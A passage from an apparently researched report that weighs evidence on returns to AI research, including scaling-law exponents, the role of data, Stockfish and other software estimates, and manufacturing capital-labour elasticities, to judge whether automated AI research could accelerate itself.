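reducible loss is proportional to C^(−0.093) for the Transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM

where C is training compute. Every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers saved a factor of 352.

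A second change, in how developers divided compute between model size and data, also mattered more at large scale. Until 2022, developers followed advice to spend most of a growing compute budget on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues then showed that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that following the new advice reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets. All the remaining innovations together contributed a factor of 2.6, which brings the total reduction to a factor of about 3,360.

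Spread over 11 years, that is a 2.1-fold improvement a year at the frontier, compared with at most 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues give 2.5 at the frontier and 1.5 at small scale for the same research, but the revised paper supports the lower frontier figure. If research effort was equal at both scales, r for small experiments would be up to 55% of r for frontier training, instead of the 44% implied by a frontier figure of 2.5.

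The frontier figure is much less certain than the small-scale one because the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, while the extrapolation extends to about 10^22. If the true difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or from 1.8 to 2.6 times a year. Researchers have also spent far less time learning how to train large LSTMs well, and better settings might narrow the gap.

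The small-scale finding does not rely on extrapolation, but it concerns loss on a fixed collection of web text, so it does not cover progress that appears only in post-training or only on benchmarks.

### If training compute stopped growing

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if training budgets kept growing about fourfold a year but nobody invented anything, a modern Transformer's efficiency would still appear to rise by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because its advantage widens with larger training runs. It would not rise at all relative to a slightly simpler Transformer. Some of the measured growth in A may therefore reflect growth in compute rather than new inventions.

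This part of the measured growth would stop as soon as training compute stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues add that new methods might also become harder to find, because a design that performs very well in large training runs can look unremarkable in small ones.

A stall in compute growth would not rule out jumps in efficiency at existing scale. By one estimate, Transformers were already about 77 times as efficient as LSTMs at 2017 compute budgets. A comparable invention would give even a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips an immediate gain in efficiency, though not the further gains that come with more compute.

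Whitfill and colleagues calculate how much a slowdown in compute growth could delay AI capabilities if algorithms depend on compute. In their model, investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, and METR's time horizon grows in proportion to compute. If OpenAI's compute grows as the company projects, an AI model that completes month-long tasks with 80% reliability arrives 7 years later than the simple trend implies. But their assumptions rule out software improving itself on fixed hardware, so the delay is not evidence against such self-improvement.

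When training budgets multiply every year, researchers have good reason to look for methods that will pay off in next year's larger runs, and little reason to perfect small models. This could also explain why progress favoured large scale. If so, researchers would change direction once compute stopped growing, and the small-scale record would underestimate what they could achieve.

Ho, at Epoch AI, suspects that large gains at fixed compute are hard to find, because otherwise someone would have found them. Their absence is weaker evidence of this if, as the reading above suggests, few people were looking. But universities and small companies have always had small budgets and an interest in using them well, so a lack of interest is unlikely to fully explain slow progress at small scale.

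Epoch AI also reports that capabilities recently improved for a year with little growth in training compute. This suggests that progress does not depend entirely on larger training runs, although Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause.

### Model size and data as complements

The formula for loss also shows how far developers can replace data with larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this trade-off on a large scale by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla learned from four times as much data and performed better on a wide range of tests.

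Suppose that the two exponents are equal, at about 0.35. The reducible loss is then u × N^(−0.35) + v × D^(−0.35). Raising this sum to the power −1/0.35 turns it into a CES function of model size and data, with rho = −0.35 and

sigma = 1 / (1 + 0.35), or about 0.74

Model size and data are therefore complements. The table shows what happens if a developer starts with the most efficient mix of the two for its compute budget, then loses part of its data and tries to reach the same loss with a larger model.

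| Data remaining | Model size needed | Training compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 2.5 times | 1.25 times |
| One quarter | 16 times | 4 times |
| One seventh | 42,000 times | 6,000 times |
| One eighth | impossible | impossible |

A larger model can make up for halving the data with little extra compute, but no model is large enough to make up for removing seven-eighths of it. If the amount of data stays the same, even an infinitely large model would only halve the reducible loss. A developer could achieve the same reduction by increasing both model size and data 7.2-fold, which would take 52 times the compute.

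These numbers are illustrative because the exponents are uncertain. The original fit gave 0.339 for model size and 0.285 for data. When the exponents differ, sigma varies with the mix of inputs, here between 0.75 and 0.78. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to 240 of the original results and estimated v at about 2,085 instead of 411, with a standard error of 1,293. With v that large, the exponent on data must be about 0.35 to keep the data term the same size at 100 billion tokens, which is close to the assumption of equal exponents.

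Other training text can give quite different values. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), the exponents for one collection of text are 0.471 and 0.874, which would put sigma between 0.53 and 0.68. The formula may also be too simple, since it adds the effects of size and data without letting them interact. *Skaling* (2026) tests an alternative that lets them interact. On one large set of training runs, its errors in predicting the loss of larger models are about a third of the Chinchilla formula's. If the effects do interact, no single value of sigma describes the trade-off.

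All of these estimates of sigma are below 1, but they apply to training a single model, not to the research that improves training methods. They therefore don't measure how well computers can replace researchers.

The formulas also do not cover reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes and failures. The model uses compute to produce much of its own training data, so a developer can no longer choose the amounts of compute and data separately. The results also depend on the quality of the tasks and on how reliably a computer can grade the answers, which the formulas leave out. Cunningham and colleagues note that the equivalent formulas for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished.

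### Better algorithms or better data

The residual method cannot tell whether algorithms learn more from each token or the tokens themselves contain more useful information. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that most of the efficiency gain came from needing less data rather than fewer parameters. Between a 2012 model and GPT-3, data efficiency accounted for 17% of the improvement in performance and parameter efficiency for 2%. Larger models and datasets accounted for the rest.

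Cunningham and colleagues cite this as a reason to think that a shortage of data will not stop progress, because algorithms keep getting more out of the data available. But the result would look the same if developers had found better text rather than better algorithms. Ho has since called the result weak evidence because small changes in the fitting procedure sometimes reversed it.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data explains most of the residual. He notes that Qwen3, released in 2025, has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. He attributes the difference to a larger training set that closely matches the skills developers want and includes large amounts of synthetic math and programming problems. Millidge says he has no detailed evidence, and proposes training old and new designs on old and new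 data to see which change matters more.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined publicly available model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025 and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At up to 10^19 operations of training compute, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 compared with the oldest, and the newest design reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

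Combining the design and data improvements raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so they did not fully compound. However, design and data affected benchmark scores mostly independently, since adding one effect for design and one for data explained 88% of the variation in scores between combinations.

The experiment supports Millidge at small scale, but his claim concerns the largest models. Patel and Han expect careful selection of text to help small models most, because a large model can absorb more text of mixed quality. They also point out that many design improvements save little compute in small runs but make very large runs possible. Their benchmarks also favoured some kinds of data. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than ordinary web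 pages, probably because the tests reward knowledge of everyday English prose.

The yearly rate of 1.57 is close to the small-scale figure from Gundlach and colleagues, although the two experiments measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the data, and instead used published results to estimate its contribution at about 3. They measured loss on a fixed collection of text, which captures little of the benefit of data that improves other skills, so the newer experiment's higher figure for data does not contradict theirs.

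### Producing data

If better data causes much of the progress, forecasts need to account for where the data comes from. Researchers produce much of it with the same inputs they use to improve algorithms. They write programs that filter web pages, then train small models to check whether the filtering helped. Patel and Han report AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could do this work easily, because they can test each change by experiment. Progress in data might then speed up along with the rest of AI research.

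Other data requires people outside the laboratory. Millidge describes developers paying doctors and scientists to write questions with worked answers, and commissioning environments for reinforcement learning, such as replicas of shopping websites in which a model can practise. He puts the revenue of two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each. He guesses that spending on such data may be growing 3- to 4-fold a year, as fast as spending on compute. Leaving it out of measures of research effort would inflate r, as leaving out compute does.

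Filtering can improve a fixed archive only so far, and most of the collections in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages. Synthetic data, which AI models generate, could remove this limit by turning compute into data. Epoch AI considers it, along with distillation, the strongest reason to believe that data explains the rapid measured progress. But Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, and they regard its effectiveness as a crucial open question.

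Wider use of AI may also supply more data. Cunningham and colleagues, citing research by Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2025) on data-driven automation, write that a lack of high-quality data could hold back AI capabilities, but that when AI raises economic output, the extra activity could generate data that improves AI and raises output again. This loop is slower than one inside a laboratory because people and companies must first adopt AI, and their activity must leave usable records.

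Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow an acceleration but not stop it. This is a judgement about future learning methods, and the experiments so far are little help in checking it because they don't cover synthetic data or reinforcement learning.

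## Time series for software and the returns to research effort

Training records show how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown, but estimating r also requires the growth rate of research input. AI companies publish little about how many researchers they employ or how much computing power those researchers use. Forecasters have therefore estimated r for other kinds of software, where the records are better, and adjusted the results for language models.

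Most of the underlying estimates come from Erdil and colleagues, who applied the Jones equation to five kinds of software as well as to American TFP. They had hundreds of observations for one of the five, a chess program, but only a single average growth rate for each of the other four.

### A chess program

Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers publish the strength of successive versions and the number of tests they run on proposed changes.

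They measure strength in Elo points, the rating system that chess players use, in which the gap between two ratings predicts the results of games between the players. Elo ratings cannot serve directly as A. Their zero point is arbitrary, so a percentage change in a rating means nothing, whereas the Jones equation describes percentage growth. Erdil and colleagues instead worked out how much extra computing time an old version would need to play as well as a new one. The Stockfish project had measured how many points the program gains when it runs faster. On those measurements, a gain of E points is worth as much as multiplying the program's speed by

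exp(E / 143)

A gain of 99 points therefore counts as a doubling of A, and a gain of 198 points as a quadrupling.

Erdil and colleagues measured research input (I) by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the project's shared testing platform, averaged over 30 days. This counts experiments instead of people. If the number of programmers grew more slowly than the number of tests, total research input grew more slowly than this measure, and r is higher than the estimate.

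In 2020, the developers added a small neural network that judges how good a position is, and efficiency jumped. Such a jump would be nearly impossible under a statistical model that allows only small random fluctuations, which could distort the model's estimates of lambda and beta. Erdil and colleagues therefore chose a model that also allows sudden upward jumps, but the histories they simulated with it rarely contain one as large as the real jump.

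| | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| lambda | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| beta | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| r | 0.825 | 0.15 |

The standard error for r implies a 90% interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.1, so r could be above or below 1. The data show that beta is above 0, which means that improvements to Stockfish became harder to find.

The margins for lambda and beta are much narrower than those for the American economy because tests and efficiency did not rise in step. The evidence that research input matters is also stronger. If it had no effect, including it would improve the fit this much by chance only about 0.4% of the time, compared with 13% for TFP. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80% of the observations and used it to predict the rest. Including research input made the later observations about 16 times as probable. They chose the 80% split so that the first part would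 include the 2020 jump. Otherwise, the comparison would have depended mainly on which version of the model allowed for large jumps.

The direction of cause and effect is uncertain. Volunteers may run more tests when Stockfish seems ready to improve, which would make progress look more responsive to testing than it is. Erdil and colleagues found no outside source of variation in Stockfish testing comparable to the government budgets that Fieldhouse and Mertens used.

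Dividing the annual growth rate of efficiency (55%) by that of tests (23%) gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. The estimates differ because Stockfish was far from balanced growth. With a lambda of 0.39 and input growth of 23%, the program needs about 11 years to approach its balanced growth rate, and the record covers only about a decade. With the fitted exponents, 23% annual growth in tests would eventually sustain only about 19% annual growth in efficiency.

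The simple ratio can therefore be badly wrong for a young project. The error should be smaller for AI as a whole, because research inputs there have doubled or tripled each year and faster input growth shortens the adjustment.

With an r of 0.825, progress would also slow gradually. If fully automated AI research had Stockfish's exponents, each doubling of A would take 6% longer than the one before. After A had grown a thousandfold, its growth rate would still be 56% of its initial value.

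### One observation per field

The other four fields are computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming. SAT solvers are programs that determine whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a given number of trucks. Erdil and colleagues measured research input by counting the people who had published papers on each subject, using the publication database OpenAlex.

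| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | r (median) | 90% interval | Simple ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

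The Jones equation has three unknowns (theta, lambda and beta), and allowing for random variation adds at least one more. Fitting it in the usual way therefore takes at least four observations. With only one average growth rate per field, infinitely many combinations of values fit perfectly, so maximum likelihood cannot produce a unique estimate.

Bayesian methods avoid this by starting with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before anyone looks at the data. The analyst then gives more weight to the values that best predict what happened. Erdil and colleagues chose a deliberately vague prior, with a median r of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5. A single observation narrowed that range to the intervals in the table.

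It could do so because, under the prior, efficiency and research input typically grow exponentially together, which makes the ratio of their growth rates very informative about r. All four medians lie between that ratio and the prior's median of 1. The Bayesian estimates are therefore closely related to the simple ratio, with the advantage of a margin of error.

That margin covers only some of the uncertainty. One observation is not enough to test whether the Jones equation describes a field at all. Erdil and colleagues also found that the results depended on the time scale they built into the prior. When actual progress was much slower than the prior implied, the method tended to explain the difference with a low r.

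The efficiency figures are rough too. The highest r in the table, for SAT solvers, is one of the least well supported. It relies on a two-year doubling time for efficiency, which comes from combining the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a statement in the abstract of a 2020 paper that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

A also measures different kinds of efficiency in different fields. For computer vision, it is the inverse of the compute needed to train a system, and for reinforcement learning it is the inverse of the amount of practice a system needs. The r > 1 condition concerns how many AI researchers a laboratory can run. Stockfish's A is the closest match to that condition because it measures the computing time the program needs while playing.

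### Whom to count in a young field

The estimate for computer vision includes only authors of papers that OpenAlex classifies under both computer vision and deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks. An r of 1.45 with a nine-month doubling time for efficiency implies that the number of these authors doubled about every 13 months.

Deep learning was a small speciality in 2012, and a narrow measure of research effort that starts from a small base can grow very fast, as Bloom and colleagues found when they counted only Intel's chip research. A broader measure would grow more slowly and give a higher r. For example, if the total number of computer vision researchers doubled every three years, the same gains in efficiency would imply an r of 4.

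Either measure is defensible. Many of the new deep learning authors had presumably worked on older methods and brought their knowledge with them, so the number of authors exaggerates the new research effort in the field. But researchers who stayed with the older methods may have contributed little to the gains in efficiency. The same choice arises in chess, where an analyst could count only the people working on the leading programs or everyone who studies game-playing software.

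Erdil and colleagues report that the data usually don't show which measure of research input best explains progress, because often no measure predicts progress significantly better than assuming that research has no effect. The 90% intervals in the table are calculated as if the chosen measure were correct, so they leave out the uncertainty about which measure to use.

Changes in researcher quality have a similar effect. Counting authors gives a student publishing a first paper the same weight as an experienced scientist. If the average computer vision author contributed 10% less each year as newcomers arrived, r rises from 1.45 to about 1.74.

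Short series make all these problems worse. The reinforcement learning estimate covers only four years, so one influential method or one wave of new students could substantially change either growth rate.

### Leaving out computing power

A count of authors also leaves out experimental compute, which makes r look too high. This error matters more for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, because they assume that computing power stops growing.

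Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers doubles. An analyst who counts only researchers would calculate

r = log(3) / log(2) = 1.58

Now suppose that experimental compute grew 3.3-fold a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for computing hardware, and that researchers and compute matter equally. With a Cobb-Douglas function, total research input grew by the square root of 2 × 3.3, or 2.57-fold a year. The corrected estimate is

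r = log(3) / log(2.57) = 1.16

This is still above 1, which might suggest that fully automated research would accelerate. But with a fixed stock of chips, only half of the research input can grow. When A doubles, the number of AI researchers doubles, while experimental compute stays the same, so total research input rises by a factor of only 1.41. The number to compare with 1 is therefore r multiplied by labour's weight:

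1.16 × 0.5 = 0.58

The same record of progress has given returns of 1.58, 1.16 or 0.58, depending on what the analyst counts and what the forecast holds fixed. At 0.58, progress would slow down. That value assumes a sigma of 1 and could be lower still, because a lower sigma would make the slowdown more severe.

Reducing the compute needed for each experiment would restore part or all of the loss. If algorithmic progress reduced it half as fast as it increased the number of AI researchers, the result would be 1.16 × 0.75, or 0.87. If it reduced it just as fast, the result would return to 1.16.

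However, this can count the same benefit twice. The figure of 1.16 comes from the growth of raw computing power. If past researchers were already running more experiments on each chip, those extra experiments helped produce the historical tripling of efficiency, so the estimate already includes their effect.

The correction is legitimate if researchers used the compute saved by better algorithms to run larger experiments, to keep up with growing training runs, and would stop enlarging their experiments once hardware stopped growing. Better algorithms would then let a fixed stock of chips run more experiments each year, a benefit past researchers did not get. The effect of more efficient experiments on a forecast therefore depends on how laboratories used earlier savings as well as on how fast the compute needed per experiment falls.

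### Adjusting the figures for language models

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) try to derive an estimate for language models from the software estimates. They define r as the number of times software doubles when total research effort to date doubles. In steady growth, r equals lambda / beta.

They start with an r of 1.4 for computer vision and note that a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch AI found r for language models to be at least as high. They give less weight to the other fields. As a check, they compare the median rate at which algorithms of all kinds have improved on large problems, 28% a year, with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. This gives an r of about 4, which they say should be treated with particular caution.

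They then make three adjustments:

- **Other software improvements: up, by as much as 2 times.** Fine-tuning a trained model, giving it tools and making it produce words faster all add to the gains from more efficient training.
- **New capabilities: up, plausibly by another 2 times.** Efficiency measures how cheaply a system does what earlier systems could do, and so misses what only newer systems can do.
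- **Constant hardware: down, by about half.** Researchers could no longer count on more compute for experiments each year. They would also lose the chance to find easy improvements at scales that nobody had tried before.

The first two adjustments bring their best guess for r to between 1 and 4, and the third reduces it to between 0.5 and 2. They did not calculate these ranges. Applying both upward adjustments in full to 1.4 would give 5.6, well above the top of the first range.

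Eth and Davidson limit the reduction for hardware because they expect laboratories to find ways around compute shortages. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of its training compute. Plentiful AI labour could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts and stop unpromising runs early, and laboratories could focus on improvements that need little training. These possibilities make a smaller reduction reasonable, but none has a measured effect on r.

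### A range from 0.4 to 3.6

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, Forethought, 2025) replaces these broad ranges with a chain of specific steps.

| Step | Change | Value after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision estimate | none | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces abler AI researchers | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements after pretraining | × 1.45 | 4 |
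| Experimental compute grows less | × 0.75 | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Software gets closer to its limits by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The final 1.2 is the return to research labour alone, with experimental compute held fixed, rather than lambda / beta. It therefore corresponds to the 0.58 in the worked example, not the 1.16. Forethought's central assumptions are a lambda of 0.6, a beta of 0.25 and a weight of 0.5 on labour. Lambda / beta is then 2.4, and multiplying by the labour weight gives 1.2.

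Forethought sets a range around this median from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three in each direction, and treats equal percentage differences within it as equally likely. This puts about 58% of the probability above 1, which is why Forethought estimates a roughly 60% chance that progress speeds up after full automation. The percentage follows directly from the choice of median and range. If the median were 0.9 and the range still spanned a factor of three in each direction, it would be 45%.

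Only two steps come mainly from published measurements. One is the vision estimate, which is uncertain because it is unclear whom to count. The other is the factor of 9/16, the ratio of Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time for vision efficiency to OpenAI's 16-month figure for reaching one fixed level of performance. Starting with OpenAI's figure would have put r for computer vision at about 0.8 before any other adjustment.

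Forethought's factor of 2 for more capable AI researchers has a little evidence behind it. Doubling training efficiency produces better researchers, and the factor is how many times the number of researchers would have to double to be equally useful. Small machine learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. The factors of 1.45 and 0.75, the estimate of how close software is to its limits, and the width of the range are all judgements. Forethought says that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influence its results.

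The two steps for fixed hardware together reduce r by 58%, close to the 63% reduction in the worked example. Forethought still gets a value of r above 1 because the two upward steps nearly triple the starting figure. If the gain in ability were worth one doubling instead of two, r before the final step would be about 0.86, and progress would slow even without an approaching limit.

Ryan Greenblatt's figures for language models are annual growth of 3.5-fold in algorithmic efficiency, fourfold in compute and 1.6-fold in research labour, with a weight of 0.4 on compute. These give an r of 1.5, which falls to 0.9 if compute stops growing, just below the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration. But Greenblatt thinks the amount of useful AI labour grows roughly with the square of algorithmic efficiency, because better training makes AI researchers more capable as well as cheaper. That would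 double the 0.9 to 1.8.

Whether r appears to exceed 1 can therefore depend entirely on how much extra ability is worth compared with extra copies. Records of training efficiency contain no information about this, so estimating it would require measuring how much more research a more capable AI system does.

### Approaching the limits of software

The value of r cannot stay above 1 forever, because no algorithm could make a pocket calculator think as well as an expert. Eth and Davidson point out that, whatever r is now, it must fall to zero by the time software is as good as physically possible.

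Forethought estimates that software could still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten after AI first automates all AI research. It assumes that training such an AI will take 10^28 operations, compared with about 10^24 for everything a person learns in a lifetime. Matching human learning would therefore reduce the operations needed by about 4 factors of ten, which Forethought widens to a range of 2 to 6. It then adds 4 to 10 for ways of improving on human learning, such as better teaching material and learning methods that brains cannot use. Forethought says the total is massively uncertain.

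The model assumes that r falls by an equal amount with each doubling of software until it reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 a sixth of the way to the limit. The central estimate puts the limit 11 factors of ten away, so progress would accelerate for slightly less than two of them and slow down over the rest.

The date of automation matters for the same reason. The last step in Forethought's chain subtracts 0.5 from r because pretraining algorithms should improve by about three orders of magnitude by 2030. The earlier automation comes, the fewer of the possible gains people will have used up, and the higher r will be.

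Forethought's steady decline in r is a convenient assumption rather than a finding. In Stockfish, a new method brought a large jump in efficiency after years of smaller gains. New methods in AI could likewise keep r high for longer than a straight line implies, or returns could fall sharply once the present approach runs out of improvements. Forethought acknowledges that its straight line could be wrong in either direction.

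### Readings above and below 1

*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI's summary of its researchers' software estimates, is cautious about what the estimates imply for AI. It gives the most weight to Stockfish and calls its r, slightly below 1, weak evidence against an acceleration. It also calls an r above 1 for software in general very plausible, because the medians for the other four fields exceed 1. It describes none of those four results as statistically significant, although the published interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1.

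Epoch AI nevertheless concludes that the estimates are not strong evidence for a singularity driven by software alone. Its main reason is that hardware and software have improved at similar rates. New hardware may have let researchers explore more complex algorithms, in which case software progress would slow if hardware stopped improving. Epoch AI is more optimistic about acceleration when the computing power for running AI researchers grows too.

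Eth and Davidson draw a bolder conclusion from largely the same estimates. They think self-sustaining acceleration is at least fairly likely if hardware stays constant, though they say nobody can be confident either way. They differ from Epoch AI mainly because they start from computer vision instead of chess and add capability gains that efficiency measures leave out. Computer vision is closer to modern AI than chess is, though the chess data are much better.

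Newer estimates also suggest that r is above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that Ho and Whitfill used historical data to estimate r in three subfields of AI research and obtained central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, but they warn that the data are limited and the models highly simplified.

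That conclusion covers only diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues treat a shortage of experimental compute as a separate obstacle and find the evidence on it mixed. If Ho and Whitfill's values describe total research input, and labour makes up half of it, holding compute fixed would reduce the range to 0.6–0.95. Full automation would then not sustain an acceleration at any value in that range unless experiments needed less compute or AI researchers improved faster than the efficiency figures suggest.

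Better estimates need figures that only AI companies have. Chan and colleagues ask governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers. Those shares would replace the assumed weight of one half. The choice of weight alone can move the result from one side of 1 to the other.

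## Capital and labour in other industries as a stand-in for compute and researchers

Automation would greatly change the mix of people and chips in research. How far labour's weight would then fall depends on sigma, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experimental compute.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first paper to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers at AI companies. Lacking such an estimate, earlier forecasters borrowed from manufacturing, using factory buildings and machines as a stand-in for compute and factory workers as a stand-in for researchers. Economists have measured the elasticity between capital and labour for six decades because it helps determine how income divides between workers and owners of capital. According to Tadepalli, models of AI-driven growth still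 draw on these estimates to set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67.

### Wages and machines in American factories

The estimate that entered the AI debate comes from *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021). Economists cannot estimate sigma from economy-wide data over time alone, because if factories bought more machines while wages rose, they may have been responding to wages, or the machines may have improved. Oberfield and Raval avoided this problem by comparing factories in different places in the same year.

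They took their estimates for individual plants from work that also appears in Raval (2018), in *The Micro Elasticity of Substitution and Non-Neutral Technology*. The data cover more than 180,000 American plants in each manufacturing census. Raval calculated the wage in each commuting zone, an area within which people travel to work, after adjusting for workers' education and experience. He assumed that capital costs the same everywhere, so that a plant in a high-wage area faces a higher price of labour relative to capital. Its spending then reveals sigma:

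log(capital cost / labour cost) = (sigma − 1) × log(local wage) + other factors

Suppose wages are 10% higher in one area. If sigma is 1, plants there use about 10% more capital per worker, and the ratio of capital costs to labour costs stays the same. If sigma is 0.4, they use only about 4% more, so capital costs fall by about 6% relative to labour costs.

The estimates for all plants lie between 0.3 and 0.5. They could be too close to 1 if wages are high in some areas because the factories there use unusual technology. Oberfield and Raval therefore repeated the analysis using only wage differences that came from other sources, such as growth in local industries outside manufacturing or a pleasant climate, which lets employers pay less. This gave estimates of about 0.3 to 0.6.

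A whole industry can substitute more easily than a single plant. When wages rise, plants that rely on machines can undercut plants that rely on workers, and customers switch to them. In simplified form, Oberfield and Raval combine the two effects as

industry elasticity = (1 − h) × plant elasticity + h × response of plant size to costs

where h, between 0 and 1, measures how much plants differ in their reliance on capital. In 1987, the plant elasticity averaged 0.43, h about 0.1 and the response to costs 2.9. This gives 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9, or 0.68. Shifts between industries raised the elasticity for manufacturing as a whole to 0.72.

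The estimated elasticity of substitution between capital and labour had fallen to 0.54 by 2007, and the published version of the paper gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7. AI forecasters usually cite an earlier version, Oberfield and Raval (2014), which reported a stable value of about 0.7.

### Publication bias

Other methods give different estimates of sigma, ranging from 0.5 to 1.6 in the studies that Oberfield and Raval list. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9 when each study counted equally, close to the Cobb-Douglas value of 1.

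Much of that average reflects which results researchers choose to report. A negative sigma makes little economic sense, so a researcher who gets one by chance will probably try a different method. An estimate that is too high by chance is harder to recognise as an error. If researchers discard only the low values, the least precise studies will tend to report the highest estimates. Gechert and colleagues found this pattern. They also found 30 estimates just above the usual threshold for statistical significance and only 9 just below it.

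Correcting for this bias reduced the average to 0.5. Gechert and colleagues then gave more weight to the methods they consider best, such as comparing industries instead of countries, and arrived at 0.3, with a 95% upper bound of 0.6. They acknowledge that this choice of methods is subjective. But correcting for publication bias alone puts the average well below 1, so the 0.7 used in the AI debate is a fairly generous estimate of how easily capital and labour replace each other.

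### The ceiling

Let researchers L and compute both start at 1, and let s be compute's initial share of research spending. With compute fixed, the CES function becomes

I = ( (1 − s) × L^rho + s )^(1/rho)

If rho is negative, L^rho approaches zero as L grows without limit, so research input can never rise above

s^(1/rho)

times its starting value. The table shows how many times research input grows when s is 0.5.

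| rho | sigma | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.05 | 0.95 | 3.1 | 24 | 140 | about 1 million |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

Halving rho squares the ceiling. A sigma of 0.83 and a sigma of 0.95 would be hard to tell apart in most economic data, yet the first limits research to 32 times its starting value and the second to a million times. With ten times as many researchers, the two values give about the same result, so even a laboratory that tried this would learn little about the ceiling.

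The ceiling also depends on compute's starting share of the budget. At rho = −0.4, the ceiling is 20 if that share is 30%, and 2.4 if it is 70%. Duplicated work reduces the gain in progress further. With a lambda of 0.6, a 32-fold rise in research input makes progress only eight times as fast.

Progress would stop accelerating long before research input reached the ceiling. If the compute needed per experiment doesn't fall, progress on a fixed stock of chips accelerates only while r times labour's weight exceeds 1. That weight starts at 0.5 in the table and falls as the number of AI researchers grows. With the r of 2.4 that Davidson and Houlden assumed, it must stay above 0.42. If the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A, the weight drops below 0.42 once A has risen 2.3-fold at rho = −0.4, 5.4-fold at −0.2, and about 840-fold at −0.05.

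Research can therefore be much faster than it is today without being able to speed itself up further. At rho = −0.2, a thousand times as many researchers would raise research input tenfold, but labour's weight would then be only 0.2, so r would have to exceed 5 for progress to keep accelerating.

### Epoch AI's case for an early stop

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* applied the manufacturing estimate to AI. It assumes that research needs both experimental data and researchers' ideas, and that neither can fully replace the other. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of sigma for AI research, so it used the 0.7 from manufacturing as an example. It concluded that a software-only acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

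Epoch AI does not show how it reached that figure, but the condition above gives a similar answer. At rho = −0.4, acceleration ends within a tenfold improvement unless r is above about 3.5.

It also points out that software libraries and AI coding tools have already automated much of the programming in research without causing an explosion of progress. This is evidence about how well one research task can replace another, and only indirect evidence about researchers and experiments. The evidence predates the spring of 2025, so we can learn little from it about the effect of newer coding tools.

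Epoch AI calls all of this evidence low-quality and does not rule out a sigma of 1 or more for AI research. It still thinks forecasters should treat a software-only singularity as unlikely by default.

### Davidson's replies

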